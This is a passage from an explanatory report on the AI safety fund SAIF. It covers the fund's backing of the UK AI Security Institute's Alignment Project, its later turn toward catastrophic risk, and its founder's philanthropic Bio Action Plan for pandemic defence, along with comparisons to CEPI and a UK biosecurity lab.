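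## Work with the UK government and the turn to catastrophic risk

SAIF's clearest link to alignment research is a British government programme rather than a company in its portfolio. The programme, called the Alignment Project, pays outside researchers to work on alignment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models and studies their dangers, runs it. The government named SAIF as a backer when it launched the project on 30 July 2025, less than four months after Ralston announced the fund.

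### The Alignment Project

The project started with more than £15 million and offered three kinds of support, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science could apply for grants of up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits for experiments that most universities could not afford. Private investors would put venture capital into companies developing "commercial alignment solutions". The government also used Ralston's argument about trust, calling the lack of it one of the largest barriers to AI adoption.

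By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million. OpenAI put in £5.6 million. Microsoft also contributed, but the UK government did not specify the amount in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At the same time, AISI awarded its first 60 grants to projects in eight countries.

More than 800 applications for the grants came from 466 institutions, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and £27 million across 60 projects averages £450,000 each.

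AISI chose three projects to show the range, none of them a startup that a venture fund could buy shares in. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the Alignment Project, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying how rules and incentives could constrain AI systems, including when a system should deliberately forget what it has learned about a user. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

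### What SAIF contributes

The government listed SAIF as a backer at the launch and again in February 2026, and AISI's website still listed it in August. None of these sources gives an amount for SAIF or names a company or researcher that it has funded through the project. The only cash amount they give for a single backer is OpenAI's £5.6 million.

SAIF's role is probably to invest in startups that come out of the research. It funds only for-profit companies, and the UK AI Security Institute describes the coalition as partly venture capital. If the Stanford researchers started a company to sell a product based on their training method, for instance, SAIF could offer it the usual $100,000. That is about £75,000, slightly more than the smallest grant but less than 0.3% of the £27 million. No such investment had come to light within months of the first grants, but research often takes years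 to produce a company.

The venture part of the project may also be minor. In February the government summarized the support as grants, computing and mentoring from AISI's scientists, without mentioning venture capital, though AISI still offered it on its website in August.

SAIF's fellow backers include companies that Ralston criticises. Anthropic was a backer from the start and OpenAI has provided about a fifth of the money, yet Ralston told TIME that nearly every frontier lab was behaving irresponsibly. This isn't really inconsistent, because a critic of the labs can still want them to pay for outside research, especially when a government body runs the selection. However, the labs get some good publicity from it, and the research could help them build more capable products as well as safer ones.

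The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026, and in March it still expected to, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August it was telling applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. A general shortage of money seems unlikely to be the cause, because the government promised AISI a further £120 million in October, according to The News International's *World’s first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics* (2026).

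A shortage of staff is a more plausible reason for the missing round. Researchers from the AISI team that ran the project have founded an organisation called Resolution, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a non-profit. Neither his account nor AISI's notice connects the departures to the missing round, so the staffing explanation is a guess.

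Resolution has much more money than the Alignment Project had. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The Alignment Project's £27 million is worth roughly $36 million. Resolution plans to pass a small part of its grant on to other researchers, which may partly make up for the lost round. Fewer government grants probably mean fewer research groups that could produce alignment startups for SAIF to fund.

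### A change of focus

In August 2026 TIME reported that Ralston's team had become "a little less optimistic" that they were making a difference. SAIF then began to focus more on catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or of people losing control of AI. TIME is the only source for this change and does not report when or why it happened, or which investments followed.

The team's doubts were probably about safety rather than financial returns. Most startups funded in 2025 would still be years from a sale, so the team could not yet know how well the investments would pay. But it could compare what the companies were building with how fast AI was advancing. The team may have decided that the companies were solving minor problems, that the dangers were growing faster than the companies could, or that $100,000 was too little to change much. The last reason would help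 explain why Ralston's next project was so much bigger.

A fund that focuses more on catastrophic risk will presumably turn down some startups it would have backed before. It has less reason to invest in a company that catches invoice fraud and more reason to invest in one that screens orders for synthetic DNA. But the screening company may have few customers unless a law requires DNA suppliers to check their orders, while the fraud company has obvious ones. SAIF may therefore have to accept lower returns. Ralston can accept that with his own money, but any outside investors might object.

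### The Bio Action Plan

Ralston also launched a non-profit in 2026 to help develop the Bio Action Plan, which calls for $2.5 billion in philanthropic money to defend against pathogens and pandemics. TIME does not name the non-profit or the plan's other authors, or report how the plan would divide the money or how much donors have given. OpenAI announced a separate plan with a similar name in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*.

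TIME's explanation is that AI is lowering the barriers to biological engineering. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) make a similar case in *Biosecurity Strategy*, a BlueDot guide. They argue that bioengineering is getting cheaper and AI models are getting better at biology, so small groups may gain abilities that only governments used to have. Attackers could benefit as soon as better software comes out, whereas defenders need physical equipment that takes far longer to produce. AI can also help defenders, for example by speeding up vaccine design, but a vaccine still has to go through trials and manufacture.

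Existing institutions offer little protection against deliberate attacks. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but has no means of enforcement. Scharfman and Strahle point out that the international unit supporting it has four staff and an annual budget of $2.2 million, about half the revenue of an average American McDonald's.

They sort the physical and technical defences into four layers: delay, detect, withstand and combat. Coefficient Giving already funds work that fits this scheme, according to its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. This work includes metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample such as sewage and so can reveal a virus nobody was looking for. It also includes affordable respirators for essential workers and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that disinfects the air in shared rooms. TIME does not report whether the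 Bio Action Plan would pay for any of these.

Such defences would be useful even if AI never helped anyone build a weapon. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which arose naturally, killed an estimated 50 million people. This makes biodefence a fairly safe choice for donors who are unsure how dangerous AI will become. It would do much less to address the risk Ralston fears, that AI systems will escape human control, except by limiting the harm from one weapon such a system might use.

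The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is asking for the same amount, $2.5 billion. It launched its appeal on 13 February 2026, according to MyJoyOnline's *CEPI unveils new plan to protect the world from deadly disease outbreaks*. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* reports that CEPI expects to need $3.6 billion over five years and already has $1.1 billion. CEPI wants the world to be able to develop, make and deliver a vaccine within 100 days of an outbreak.

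CEPI is much better placed to raise the money. It can ask governments as well as philanthropists, it can cite its vaccine programmes, and its backers include the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. Ralston's non-profit is new and, according to TIME, the plan relies on philanthropy alone. The two will probably approach some of the same donors.

A British project announced in October 2026 is much smaller than Ralston's plan. The government is putting £100 million into a biosecurity lab that will use AI to develop treatments and vaccines for new pathogens. According to Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, the two companies have promised up to £200 million more in credits and model access rather than cash. The $2.5 billion in Ralston's plan is about 18 times the government's share.

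The timing may help Ralston, as Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. But the Bio Action Plan would need nearly 16 times Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for Resolution. A campaign this large also needs a public advocate, and Ralston told TIME that he had been reluctant to become one and that "maybe that's a failing."

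### Profit and philanthropy

Asking for donations is consistent with what Ralston wrote in 2025, when he accepted that profit alone was unlikely to deal with existential threats. For example, if a respirator factory costs $10 million a year to keep ready and the chance of a severe pandemic is 2% a year, the factory must earn $500 million when one comes to break even on average. Its owners might wait decades for a pandemic, and governments might then cap the price of respirators. Few investors would accept those terms, so a donor or a government has to pay for the factory in advance.

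Ralston, however, once expected the market to do some of this work. The fund's original list of investment areas included early warning of new pathogens, and SAIF has backed companies working on biothreats. He had also doubted that philanthropy and regulation would be enough, but he is now asking philanthropists for roughly 800 times the estimated total of SAIF's cheques. Safety startups may still make money, as he predicted, but his team's loss of optimism is a reason to doubt that backing them would do much about the worst dangers.

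Some products could serve both purposes. If the 100 people in an office each missed three days a year because of airborne infections, at a cost of $300 a day, far-UVC lamps that prevented a fifth of those absences would save the employer $18,000 a year, which might be enough to pay for the lamps. They would also slow the spread of a dangerous new virus. A fund like SAIF could back the company that makes them, while philanthropists paid for stockpiles and sewage monitoring, which have no everyday buyer.

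Running both a fund and a non-profit creates a possible conflict of interest. The Bio Action Plan could steer donors' money towards the kinds of products that SAIF's biothreat companies sell, and SAIF would gain if those companies grew. TIME does not report that this has happened, but donors would have good reason to ask which companies SAIF owns shares in and who decides where the money goes.
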